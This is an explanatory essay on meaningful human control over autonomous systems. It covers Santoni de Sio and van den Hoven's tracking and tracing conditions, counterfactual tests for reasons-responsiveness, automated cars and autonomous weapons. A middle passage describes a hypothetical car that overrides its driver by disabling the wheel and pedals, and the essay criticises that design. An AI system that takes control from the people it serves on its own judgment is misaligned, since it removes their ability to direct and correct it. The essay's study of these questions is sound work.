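# Tracking and tracing: meaningful human control when a system's design discourages people from using it

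## What meaningful human control means and where the idea came from

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over a system that keeps some person morally responsible for what the system does. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers now also apply it to cars, medical robots and decision-making software. It is stricter than the everyday sense of control, in which anyone who can stop a machine controls it.

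A hypothetical driver is using a car with partial driving automation (Level 2 on the scale from the standards body SAE International). The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for the drive. The driver's hands are free and the brakes work. Over several months, though, the driver has learned not to brake, because touching the pedal sets off a loud chime and switches off the automation, which takes half a minute to switch back on. Nearly every time, the car would have slowed down anyway. One evening it does not slow down for a stationary van. The driver sees the van in good time but waits for the car to react, and brakes too late.

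Was the driver who hit the van in control? They could have braked earlier and prevented the crash. But months of using this car would make an ordinary person hesitate in the same way, and the people who chose the chime and the delay were not there. Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), give one of the leading accounts of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They hold that designers have to find out when drivers are "in practice able and motivated to do their part". This driver was able to brake, but the car's design had worn away their motivation to do so.

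### From autonomous weapons to cars and hospitals

People discussed "human control" over weapons before they used the phrase "meaningful human control". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces the idea of human control to a 2010 statement by arms-control experts, a 2012 US Department of Defense directive and other sources. The word "meaningful" came from *Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on British policy by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons.

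The British government had promised in Parliament that weapon systems would "always be under human control". A 2011 note from its Ministry of Defence was less firm. It described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and one that could be entirely legal. The organisation Article 36 replied that some human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, and that this alone is not enough control. If so, a promise of human control rules out almost nothing unless it says more about what that control involves. Article 36 asked for meaningful control over each attack. At a minimum, it said, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects; the operator must start the attack by a positive action; and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable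 for the result.

Diplomats quickly adopted the phrase. Many states welcomed the concept in May 2014 at an expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva, held by the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) attributes part of this success to "constructive ambiguity": governments that disagreed about a great deal could all endorse the words. The phrase also let delegates avoid a persistent dispute over what "autonomous" means and discuss how much control people ought to have, which seemed an easier question. The British ministry applied "autonomous" only to systems that understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no existing weapon does. The American definition covered any weapon that, once activated, selects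 and engages targets without further human intervention, which arguably includes a landmine.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that without a definition the term risked being only "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They found that some people already used it to mean a principle for designing weapons so that soldiers can comply with the existing laws of war, while others meant a new legal requirement that could make a weapon unlawful even if its use broke no existing rule. In November 2026, the convention's 128 member states failed to agree on negotiating a binding treaty. They instead gave an expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and left its legal force undecided (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

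Outside Geneva, the idea spread to civilian machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued for this extension, saying that transport accidents, medical care and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. By 2024 there was enough work to fill a research handbook. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, its editors, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), named four fields of application: automated mobility, decision-support and recommender systems, robots in medicine and care, and military AI. They also described what makes control hard in all four. Some systems work faster than people can follow, so a driver may have too little time to react when the automation disengages. Many use neural networks that even their designers struggle to understand. Many companies, regulators and users, with different interests,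 also shape how any one system behaves.

The driver who hit the van does not fit this list well. The driver had time to brake, and seeing a van does not require understanding a neural network. This is a reason to treat discouragement as a separate problem. Abbink and colleagues' caution that more human control is not always better also applies here. For example, a self-driving car designed to keep an impaired driver from interfering may save lives.

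Much of the concern in all these fields is about responsibility gaps, cases in which blame for a harm seems fitting but no person fairly deserves it. Horowitz and Scharre give a military example in which a weapon malfunctions and strikes the wrong target, which the person who launched it never chose. Philosophers disagree about how often such gaps occur, but fear of them did much to draw attention to meaningful human control.

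### Why a human "in the loop" is not enough

Keeping a person "in the loop", where they must approve what the machine does or can stop it, is an obvious remedy, but it does not guarantee meaningful control. Roff and Moyes (2016) give an example in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for the Geneva delegates. Someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, with no clear awareness of what is going on, is in the loop but controls nothing of substance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven develop this intuition into three separate reasons why a person's presence is not enough.

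A person may have influence over the wrong part of the process, or too little information to use the influence they have. For example, an operator may be able to abort any launch but have no say in how the software draws up its list of targets, where the morally important choices lie. If the screen shows only a set of coordinates, the operator also cannot tell a good target from a bad one.

A person may also lack the psychological capacity to respond properly in the circumstances, or not understand what the system can really do, even if their deliberate actions make a substantial difference to the outcome. This point bears most directly on the driver. The driver could influence the right part of the process by pressing the brake pedal, and seeing the van provided all the information needed, but the driver was not ready to act on it. The driver may also have falsely believed that the car brakes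 for every stationary vehicle. Months of experience supported that belief, so it is hard to attribute the mistake to simple carelessness.

The remaining reason is legal. Some forms of liability, such as strict liability, require only that a person had fairly simple causal control over the harm, but criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government could appoint an officer to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, but the appointment would not give the officer any of these, so it would not by itself close the responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that holding such a person responsible may be morally unfair and difficult to enforce in court.

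Scholars disagree about whether human presence is necessary for control, even if it is not sufficient. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, insist that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders can keep control without this if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work across a distance in space and time, but they doubt that present procedures secure it, because a commander who follows every step may still not understand the weapon. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) goes further than Roorda and argues that a machine with nobody in the loop can extend its user's will instead of replacing it, and that such a machine is inherently under meaningful human control.

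An ordinary case from air combat supports the view that distance is not the problem. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and computers then guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful human control, and it is hard to disagree with them. The pilot has control without ever seeing the target, while it is doubtful that the driver had control despite looking straight at the van with a foot near the pedal. A person's position relative to the loop is therefore a poor measure of control.

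### Guidance control

For a better measure, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to the philosophy of free will, where people have argued for centuries about what it takes to control one's own actions. They took up a theory, published by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza in 1998, that moral responsibility for an action requires guidance control. A person has guidance control when the action comes from a mechanism that is reasons-responsive and the person's own. A "mechanism" here is simply the process that leads to the action, such as careful deliberation or a compulsion.

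A mechanism is reasons-responsive if it enables the person to recognise reasons for and against acting, and to act on them, across a range of circumstances. We can test this by keeping the mechanism fixed and varying the reasons. For example, someone with agoraphobia might stay indoors while a person in the street needs help, even though helping would carry no serious risk. They see a strong reason to go out, but the phobia makes it extremely difficult to act on that reason, and would do much the same if the reason were stronger. Potent drugs can have a similar effect, and they excuse what a person does under their influence, at least if the person is not to blame for having taken them. In both cases the behaviour comes from the person's own mind but does not adjust to reasons as it should.

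Fischer and Ravizza require only moderate responsiveness, so a person need not respond to every good reason in every situation. The person also need not be able to bring about the alternative situations used to check for responsiveness. Those situations reveal a disposition of the actual mechanism, much as one can know that a glass is fragile without dropping it.

A mechanism can respond very well to reasons without the person owning it in the relevant sense. Someone who has been brainwashed may weigh considerations fluently and change course when those considerations change, but the reasons they act on are somebody else's. Manipulation undermines responsibility in the same way. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, a person owns a mechanism only if they have taken responsibility for it. That means seeing that their decisions have effects in the world and that others may praise or blame them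 for those effects, and holding both views on the basis of suitable evidence. A person can take responsibility without controlling every step. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin. That person has chosen to rely on a random procedure and cannot blame the coin for the result.

The driver falls somewhere among these extreme contrast cases. Waiting for the car to brake is not a phobia, since the same driver might well have braked at once if a child had run into the road, and nobody brainwashed the driver. But the habit of waiting persisted even with a van in plain view, so it responds to reasons less well than it might. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also group "strong nudging" with brainwashing and indoctrination, and repeated chimes and delays are uncomfortably close to strong nudging.

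Guidance control is a compatibilist theory, which means it holds that people can be morally responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes, such as genes, upbringing and the workings of the brain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose it after comparing it with rival theories. Libertarians about free will tie responsibility to a special human power to escape such causes, so on their view handing any decision to a machine may seem to end responsibility for it. Sceptics about free will think that nobody is ever morally responsible for anything, so they cannot distinguish machines that preserve human responsibility from machines that destroy it. The older compatibilism of Hobbes and Hume requires only that an action flow from the person's own desires and not from external force. That condition is too weak, because the actions of someone with a serious mental disorder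 can meet it, and the driver would meet it too, since nobody forcibly kept them from braking.

The case against the libertarians is rather quick. A libertarian could say that a commander freely chose to launch an autonomous weapon and must answer for the foreseeable results. A better reason for choosing guidance control is that the aim was to set requirements engineers can design for. Engineers can at least try to build and test a system that responds to reasons, but nobody knows how to test for freedom from causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in the wider dispute about free will. They call guidance control a promising starting point, whatever its merits as a general theory of responsibility.

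Fischer and Ravizza were writing about what goes on within a single person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend their account by treating an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, an idea supported by philosophers who think the human mind extends into the tools it uses. Each half of guidance control then becomes a necessary condition on people and machines taken together. Reasons-responsiveness becomes the tracking condition, which requires a system's behaviour to change when the relevant human moral reasons, or the facts that bear on them, change. Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which requires a system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who can understand both what the system does and that others may hold them to account for it.

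## The tracking condition and how to test it

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a decision-making system to respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons that bear on the situation, however many layers of software or machinery stand between a person and the eventual effect. The "system" includes more than the machine. For a car, it includes the driver, the display, the road signs and the traffic laws.

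The words "demonstrably and verifiably" make the condition hard to meet. A system could behave well for years by luck, or because of something unrelated to what people care about. Showing that it tracks a reason means showing that it would have behaved differently if the reason had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took this idea, and the word "tracking", from Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge.

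### From knowledge to control

Many philosophers once held that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases that fit this definition but do not seem to be knowledge, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell an updated one. A viewer watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal goes to the kitchen for coffee. The viewer comes back to see Federer serving for the match, switches off the television and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. But rain had stopped play in the meantime, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. Play later resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true and well justified, but the viewer does not know that Federer won.

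Nozick's theory explains why. On his account, a person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

The viewer fails clause 3. If Federer had lost after the rain, the viewer would still believe that he had won.

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *philosophical explanations*, Nozick's clauses 3 and 4 are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen if things were different. They would add nothing if we read them as in elementary logic, where "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Since Federer did win, clause 3 would be true automatically, and clause 4 would follow from clauses 1 and 2. Barrington describes how Nozick explains these conditionals using possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might have been. Clause 3 concerns the closest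 worlds in which P is false, and clause 4 concerns nearby worlds in which P is true. In the closest world where Federer loses, it still rains, the BBC still shows the old match and the viewer is still fooled.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat a machine as the method by which someone forms beliefs. Suppose a commander uses a sensor system to find out whether children are near a target. The system tracks that fact when it would report children if they were there and would not report any if they were not.

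Moving from knowledge to control takes one more substitution, in which "S believes P" becomes "the system responds to reason R". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the result in prose, but we can write it in Nozick's form. Let R be a reason to brake, such as a stationary van in the lane:

1. R is present.
2. The system responds to R, so the car brakes.
3. If R were not present, the car would not brake.
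4. If R were present, the car would brake.

A car that brakes constantly satisfies clause 4 but fails clause 3, and a car that never brakes does the reverse. Engineers would call these failures false alarms and misses. A car that tracks R has to avoid both, in its current situation and in similar ones. An engineer can check clauses 1 and 2 by reading a log of what the car did, but clauses 3 and 4 are about what it would have done, so they need a different kind of test.

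### Right answers from the wrong feature

A log can show that a system's outputs were correct without showing what the system was responding to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an algorithm trained on labelled photographs to distinguish wolves from huskies. It classified new photographs without a mistake, but it had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolves in the photographs were standing in snow and the huskies were not.

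A photograph shows a wolf in snow and the algorithm labels it "wolf", so clauses 1 and 2 hold. If we replace the wolf with a husky and keep the background, the algorithm still labels it "wolf", so clause 3 fails. If we put the wolf on grass instead, the algorithm labels it "husky", so clause 4 fails as well. The algorithm was tracking the background instead of the animal.

Changing either the snow or the wolf while holding the other fixed would expose this. More photographs of the same kind would not, because snow and wolves would still appear together. Testing any system for tracking works the same way. The tester has to change the reason while holding everything else fixed, and check that the behaviour changes. Then the tester has to change everything else while holding the reason fixed, and check that the behaviour stays the same.

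The car that hit the van may have had a fault like this. Suppose its software responded to moving vehicles ahead but not to obstacles in general. In ordinary traffic nearly every obstacle is a moving vehicle, so for months the car would have seemed to be tracking the driver's reason to brake. A stationary van is an obstacle but not a moving vehicle, so it would expose the fault, as a husky in snow would have exposed the classifier's.

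### Facts, reasons and thresholds

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require dual tracking. The system must track the facts, so that the people who rely on it form true beliefs about the situation, and it must also track those people's moral reasons and act on them. Even a perfect classifier would meet only the first requirement. In their military example, the presence of children is a reason not to attack. If the people at the target were young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons might change, and the system's behaviour should change too. A car that detects every cyclist but passes each one with a hand's width to spare tracks the facts but not the moral reasons. A car might also fail to track the facts if its programmers told it to leave cyclists plenty of room but it can't see them at dusk.

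No real system will respond correctly in every nearby situation, particularly if it relies on statistical machine learning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept such systems, but suggest that designers may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. They expect a healthcare robot, for example, to respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. They give no figures, and a general theory probably cannot. This gives whoever sets the threshold a lot of discretion. A car that brakes for 99 out of 100 stationary vehicles might pass at one threshold and fail at another.

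Designers can also improve tracking by changing where the machine operates, rather than the machine itself. A car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane to itself, because it would never be in the situations where it cannot respond to the relevant reasons.

A system can track human reasons without doing any good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, in an unlawful attack, to gain a military advantage. They hold that the weapon satisfies the tracking condition, since it responds to the commander's (wrong) reasons and to the features of the battlefield that matter for the commander's plan. Meaningful human control is meant to prevent responsibility gaps rather than to certify that a system's use is acceptable, and there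 is no gap here because the attack is deliberate and the commander is plainly to blame for it.

### Proximal and distal reasons

The driver of a car usually has many reasons at once, and the car may respond to some and not others. To sort these reasons, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, start from the psychologist John Michon's 1985 model, which divides driving into strategic planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvring (such as overtaking) and operational control (such as steering). They think the model is too weak as an account of control, because someone could count as controlling a car that follows only their most general plans, by a process they do not understand. The model also applies equally to people and to software, although only people can be responsible for a crash.

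They also draw on the philosophy of action to distinguish proximal from distal reasons. Proximal reasons are close to the behaviour they explain, like the intention to brake now. Distal reasons are further away, like the plan to get home safely, and social norms and laws are further away still. Distance depends partly on time and partly on complexity, since a plan to get home affects the car only through many simpler intentions to turn, slow down or change lanes. Only the order of the reasons matters. A rover on Mars would obey a command to steer around a crater about 14 minutes late, but the command would still be the most proximal reason.

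People often have distal reasons without proximal ones. A train passenger wants to arrive on time but has no view about when the train should brake. Someone who gives an AI agent a goal in advance may be in a similar position.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to dual-mode vehicles, which can drive themselves some of the time and hand control back to the driver. Their main example is a fatal crash in 2016. A Tesla Model S was on "Autopilot" when its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and the car drove into it. Tesla argued in its defence that the driver had not been supervising the car properly, despite several warnings.

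The car responded well to the driver's proximal reasons. It steered and slowed down as the driver directed, switched to automated driving when asked, and gave control back at a touch of the wheel or pedals. It would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But these commands served a larger plan, to reach the destination alive, and the car failed to respond to that plan in two ways. It did not detect the lorry, and it did not detect that the driver was in no position to step in, so it never fell back on a safer course such as slowing down gradually and stopping in the emergency lane.

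The hypothetical driver's car has the same defect. It would have braked if the driver had pressed the pedal, but it did not respond to the driver's plan to get home without hitting anything. Since the driver is part of the system, a design that makes the driver slower to brake might also reduce tracking.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more control, and that better automation can increase control if it makes the car more responsive to the driver's distal reasons. Many advocates of human control would resist this conclusion. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also treat tracking as a matter of degree, so designers can ask how far a car satisfies the condition instead of only whether it does.

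To illustrate what a car should do when the driver's reasons conflict, they offer an algorithm with two rules. The car responds to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one, and among the reasons that remain it responds to the most proximal. In one story, Lucy insists on driving herself through thick fog. The car lets her until it detects a wreck in her lane, then swerves around it because her wish to get home safely outranks her intention to drive straight on. In another, John comes to the same wreck and would rather not stop, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to go and help, because a legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

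Most people would probably welcome Lucy's car and feel uneasy about John's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that they are not advocating cars like John's, and that other algorithms could give drivers more freedom. But the case shows a problem with ranking reasons by their distance from an action, because distance is not the same as moral importance. A rule against crossing a solid line is more distal than the intention to swerve around a child, and nobody wants the rule to take priority. The algorithm avoids this result only if it also includes some other distal reason, such as a duty not to injure people, and ranks that reason above the traffic rule. The moral judgment then lies in that ranking, which has to be based on something other than distance.

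They also address the worry that no machine understands reasons well enough to respond to them. They argue that the whole system has to respond, so people within it can supply some of the understanding and good design can build in the rest. For example, a kerb between a cycle lane and a car lane protects cyclists without understanding anything.

### Whose reasons, and of what kind

The definition of tracking does not specify whose reasons count, except that they must be human. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system can sometimes ignore its operator and remain under meaningful human control, provided it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or others. They suggest that an automated car should follow all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but possibly not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of those conventions. Two people who accept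 this definition could therefore still disagree about whether a particular car meets it, because they disagree about which reasons the car should respond to.

Veluwenkamp (2022) finds a further ambiguity in the word "reason". A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts. On an influential view, it is a mental state made up of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of acting, and most philosophers take it to be a fact. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative reason. Both kinds can be proximal or distal, so this distinction is independent of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's.

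Veluwenkamp objects that they and others describe tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. He bases his argument on the reasons-responsive theories of responsibility that inspired the tracking condition. According to these theories, someone with an irresistible addiction lacks control. That person acts on a motivating reason, a desire for the drug and a belief that taking it will satisfy the desire, but cannot act on the good reasons to stop. The reasons that matter for control in these theories must therefore be normative. If the tracking condition owes its appeal to those theories, it must be about normative reasons too.

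The argument is persuasive, and the van example shows why it matters. The driver waited because they believed the car was about to brake. That belief was a motivating reason to wait, but it was false, and the van was a strong normative reason to brake. A car that tracked the driver's actual intentions would have waited too.

If tracking requires a system to respond to good reasons, a commander who makes an unlawful attack poses a difficulty. A weapon that cannot respond to the laws of war seems to fail the condition, so an attack for which the commander is obviously to blame would fall outside meaningful human control. One reply is that the system includes the commander, who could have recognised the reasons against the attack and called it off, and that this capacity is enough for reasons-responsiveness.

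Veluwenkamp also argues that the framework conflicts with a popular family of moral theories. Some reasons are agent-relative, which means they refer back to the person who has them. If I should visit a woman in hospital because she is my mother, that reason is mine in a way that it is not yours. Others are agent-neutral. If I should visit her because the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, anyone who could produce as much has the same reason to do so. Classical utilitarianism holds that all moral reasons are of this second kind. The argument has three premises:

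1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part.

It follows that meaningful human control is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral. The argument depends mostly on its third premise. If a car's designer and operator have exactly the same normative reasons, we cannot tell which of them controls the car by learning that it tracks those reasons. Motivating reasons would not cause this problem, because they are mental states, and a mental state always belongs to somebody.

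Veluwenkamp sees three ways to resolve the problem. Defenders of the framework could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but that would conflict with many versions of consequentialism. They could define tracking in terms of motivating reasons and give up the support of the theories of responsibility. Or they could drop the second premise and use the tracing condition to determine who is responsible, which he finds most plausible.

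The second premise can be dropped with little loss. His evidence for it comes mostly from later work, such as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's remark that identifying whose reasons a system tracks helps to determine who is in control. The tracing condition singles out a responsible person, which the original wording of the tracking condition does not do. Without the second premise, a test of tracking can show that a car is not responding as it should, but not whom to blame.

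A different objection is that normative reasons are sometimes the wrong ones to follow. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who asks an automated car to drive to a casino, where he plans to gamble away a child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Yet if a passenger wanted to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge, it would be sensible for the car to refuse. Veluwenkamp could reply that people's right to choose their own destination is a weighty normative reason. That would explain why the car should drive to the casino, but someone would have to decide how far the right extends before anyone could test the car. Kozlovski discusses one proposal for deciding this in advance, which is to give the car explicit moral limits. For example, the car would stay off lawns except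 in an emergency, and would not evaluate its passengers' reasons for travelling.

### When reasons do not settle what to do

Kozlovski argues that even if everyone agreed on whose reasons count and which kinds, a system could still be unable to decide, because reasons often don't favour one option over the others. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and it usually doesn't. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination.

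Kozlovski argues that no existing proposal for tracking deals with choices that reasons fail to settle. Those reasons are often normative, and moral limits on a system still leave many options open. Kozlovski challenges the scale of proximal and distal reasons with the case of an officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages. Commanders have both negotiated with mutineers and executed them. Software could assign a number to each consideration and calculate the best response, but the precision would be invented, because justice and deterrence have no common unit.

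This criticism is only partly fair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that their scale gives only the relative order of reasons, which does not require a unit. But this order does not help the officer much, because justice and deterrence are both distal and the scale gives no reason to put one before the other.

Kozlovski mentions some possible remedies and leaves their development to future work. Designers could choose one reasonable way of making a vague standard precise. A person could commit to one of the options and so give themselves a new reason to prefer it, as the philosopher Ruth Chang suggests. A system could also detect these cases and pass them to a human.

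Kozlovski assumes that a system which tracks reasons must work out from them what to do. The original condition arguably requires only that the system's behaviour change when the relevant reasons change. A system could meet this condition by choosing any acceptable option and switching when that option stops being acceptable. On that reading, underdetermination is a serious problem for a designer who has to choose what the system will do, but a smaller one for a tester, who can use cases where the reasons are clear, such as a stationary van in the lane.

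### Putting numbers on reasons

Engineers need a way to represent reasons if they want to build a car that tracks them. Suryana (2026), in the Delft doctoral dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, tries to represent the reasons in an everyday dilemma. An automated car is behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road, and it can overtake only by entering a lane that the traffic rules forbid.

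In a computer simulation, Suryana gives a driver, a cyclist and a policymaker each a score between 0 and 1 for how well the car's behaviour fits their reasons. The driver wants to save time, so the driver's score stays at 1 until the car has spent ten seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist, and then falls as e^(−0.2(t − 10)), where t is the number of seconds spent that close. The cyclist wants safety and comfort, so the cyclist's score falls if the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if it stays there for more than five seconds. The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses the centre line. If any score drops below 0.7, a supervising program makes the car plan a new route, and the planner can then reduce the penalty for entering the forbidden lane.

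Without the supervising program, the car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. By then, the driver's score had fallen to zero. With the program, the driver's score triggered a new plan after about 11.5 seconds. The car overtook the cyclist, returned to its lane and arrived after 18 seconds, and all three scores went back to 1.

The simulation shows that a car can change its behaviour when a numerical stand-in for a reason changes, and that an engineer can see which number caused the change. It does not show that the number is a good stand-in. The car crossed the line because of a model of the driver's impatience, and impatience is not obviously a good reason to break a traffic rule. Suryana acknowledges that the thresholds leave out much of what human drivers consider, such as whether they can see far enough ahead to pass safely, and that the formulas still need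 calibrating against experiments.

A second simulation compares four routes: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. Each party has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The program multiplies each party's score for a route by that party's weight, adds the results, and multiplies the total by a "balance function", which is lower when the weights are uneven and zero when any party has no weight. With equal weights, the small-gap route came first and staying behind came last. This result is uncomfortable because the experts Suryana interviewed for the same dissertation consistently put safety first, and the small-gap route left the cyclist the least room of the three ways to overtake. Small changes to the weights could also abruptly change which route came first.

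The balance function is meant to discourage designers from ignoring anyone. But it depends only on the weights, so for any given set of weights it multiplies all four totals by the same number. Unless that number is zero, it cannot change which route ranks first. It can show a designer that the weights are lopsided, but it does not move the car further from the cyclist. Someone still has to choose the weights, and Kozlovski thinks reasons often leave this kind of choice open. The advantage of Suryana's method is that other people can see the choice and object to it.

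Another way to test for tracking is to ask the people who use the system. Suryana analysed interviews with 99 users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, looking for places where drivers described both what the car did and how safe they felt. Drivers generally felt safer and trusted the car more when it did what they had reason to want. But when it failed to brake or change lanes as they expected, they consistently felt less safe only if the situation was dangerous. Interviews like these can therefore miss failures that have not yet frightened anyone. The driver who hit the van, for example, might have spoken well of the car before the crash.

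## The tracing condition and the people it leads back to

A drunk driver runs someone over. At the moment of the crash, the driver cannot judge distances or react in time, so they lack the control that moral responsibility normally requires. Hardly anyone thinks this excuses them. The driver was sober when they chose to drink, knew they would be driving home, and knew the dangers of drunk driving. Their responsibility traces back to that earlier choice.

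Moral philosophers call this kind of explanation tracing. We can set it out as a rule. A person who lacks control when a harm occurs is still responsible for it if:

1. they had control over something they did earlier,
2. that earlier action led to their later lack of control, and
3. when they acted, they could reasonably have foreseen that a harm like this might follow.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote the philosopher Manuel Vargas, who remarked that nearly every side in the free will debate uses tracing with equal enthusiasm.

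Tracing can also lead away from the driver. If somebody had tampered with the brakes or drugged the driver's tea, we would trace the crash back to that person instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add a well-known case in which a captain orders a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and will have all the prisoners shot if Jim refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility for the death traces back to the captain, who created the threat, even though Jim chooses the prisoner. The captain is responsible because he arranged Jim's options, and people who design cars also arrange other people's options, though usually with much better intentions.

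### From one driver to many people and machines

The drunk-driver case involves only one person, who drinks and later crashes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing to cases with several people, such as those who design, inspect and use a car, and to cases in which an intelligent machine contributes to the result. They also combine tracing with the ownership component of guidance control.

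The resulting condition requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who:

- (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world, and
- (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

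Because the condition uses the words "in a position to understand", people can't escape it by choosing not to find out. An engineer who doesn't read the test reports is still in a position to understand the car. But the same wording makes the condition depend on how hard it is to find out, which is partly up to whoever writes the reports.

This version of tracing leads back to a person's understanding rather than to a past choice, as ordinary tracing does. That person may be a designer who left the company years ago or a user who is at the controls now. The condition also applies before anything has gone wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that it is meant to make sure somebody can act to prevent harm, as well as to find someone to blame. They describe such people as "capable and motivated", but neither clause of the condition mentions motivation. That omission matters a good deal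 when a car discourages its driver from braking.

### Why one person must satisfy both clauses

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the same person to satisfy both clauses at the same time. They illustrate this with an autonomous weapon that nobody intends to misuse. The programmers know exactly how limited it is, but they do not feel responsible for its use because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate what it can do.

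The programmers therefore satisfy clause (a) and the commanders satisfy clause (b), but no individual satisfies both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this arguably leaves a responsibility gap. If the weapon kills civilians, the programmers can say they never decided to use it, and the commanders can say they never expected it to do that.

The organisation as a whole does not satisfy the condition just because its programmers understand the weapon and its commanders accept responsibility for it. The programmers' knowledge would prevent an attack only if they thought it was their business to speak up, and the commanders' conscientiousness is of little use while they are mistaken about the weapon. If the programmers spoke up and the commanders listened, the commanders would satisfy both clauses. In practice, then, requiring one person to satisfy both clauses largely means requiring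 that the people who accept responsibility be given the knowledge, or that the people who have the knowledge take on responsibility.

The tracing condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, lists what a general would need to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The list includes how its accuracy and explosive power compare with those of human-operated weapons, whether it can comply with the laws of war where it would be used, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general might sincerely accept responsibility for the weapon and still be unable to answer half of these questions.

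Clause (b) can fail too, even where the law is clear. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite research suggesting that people who depend on computers for their decisions may come to feel less responsible for the consequences. They propose training and experience as well as new rules, because a stricter legal duty would not necessarily change how these people see their own role.

A person can satisfy clause (a) even for a modern car, which thousands of people help to build. The clause concerns what the system can do and what effects it may have, and a person can know this without knowing how every component works.

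### Checking the system beforehand

Van den Hoven had worked on a similar problem in aviation. Airliners carry collision avoidance systems, which coordinate with other aircraft nearby and steer away from them. Pilots defer to the system by default in a split-second emergency, but they can override it. Policies cover when they should, for example when the other pilot has obviously overridden theirs.

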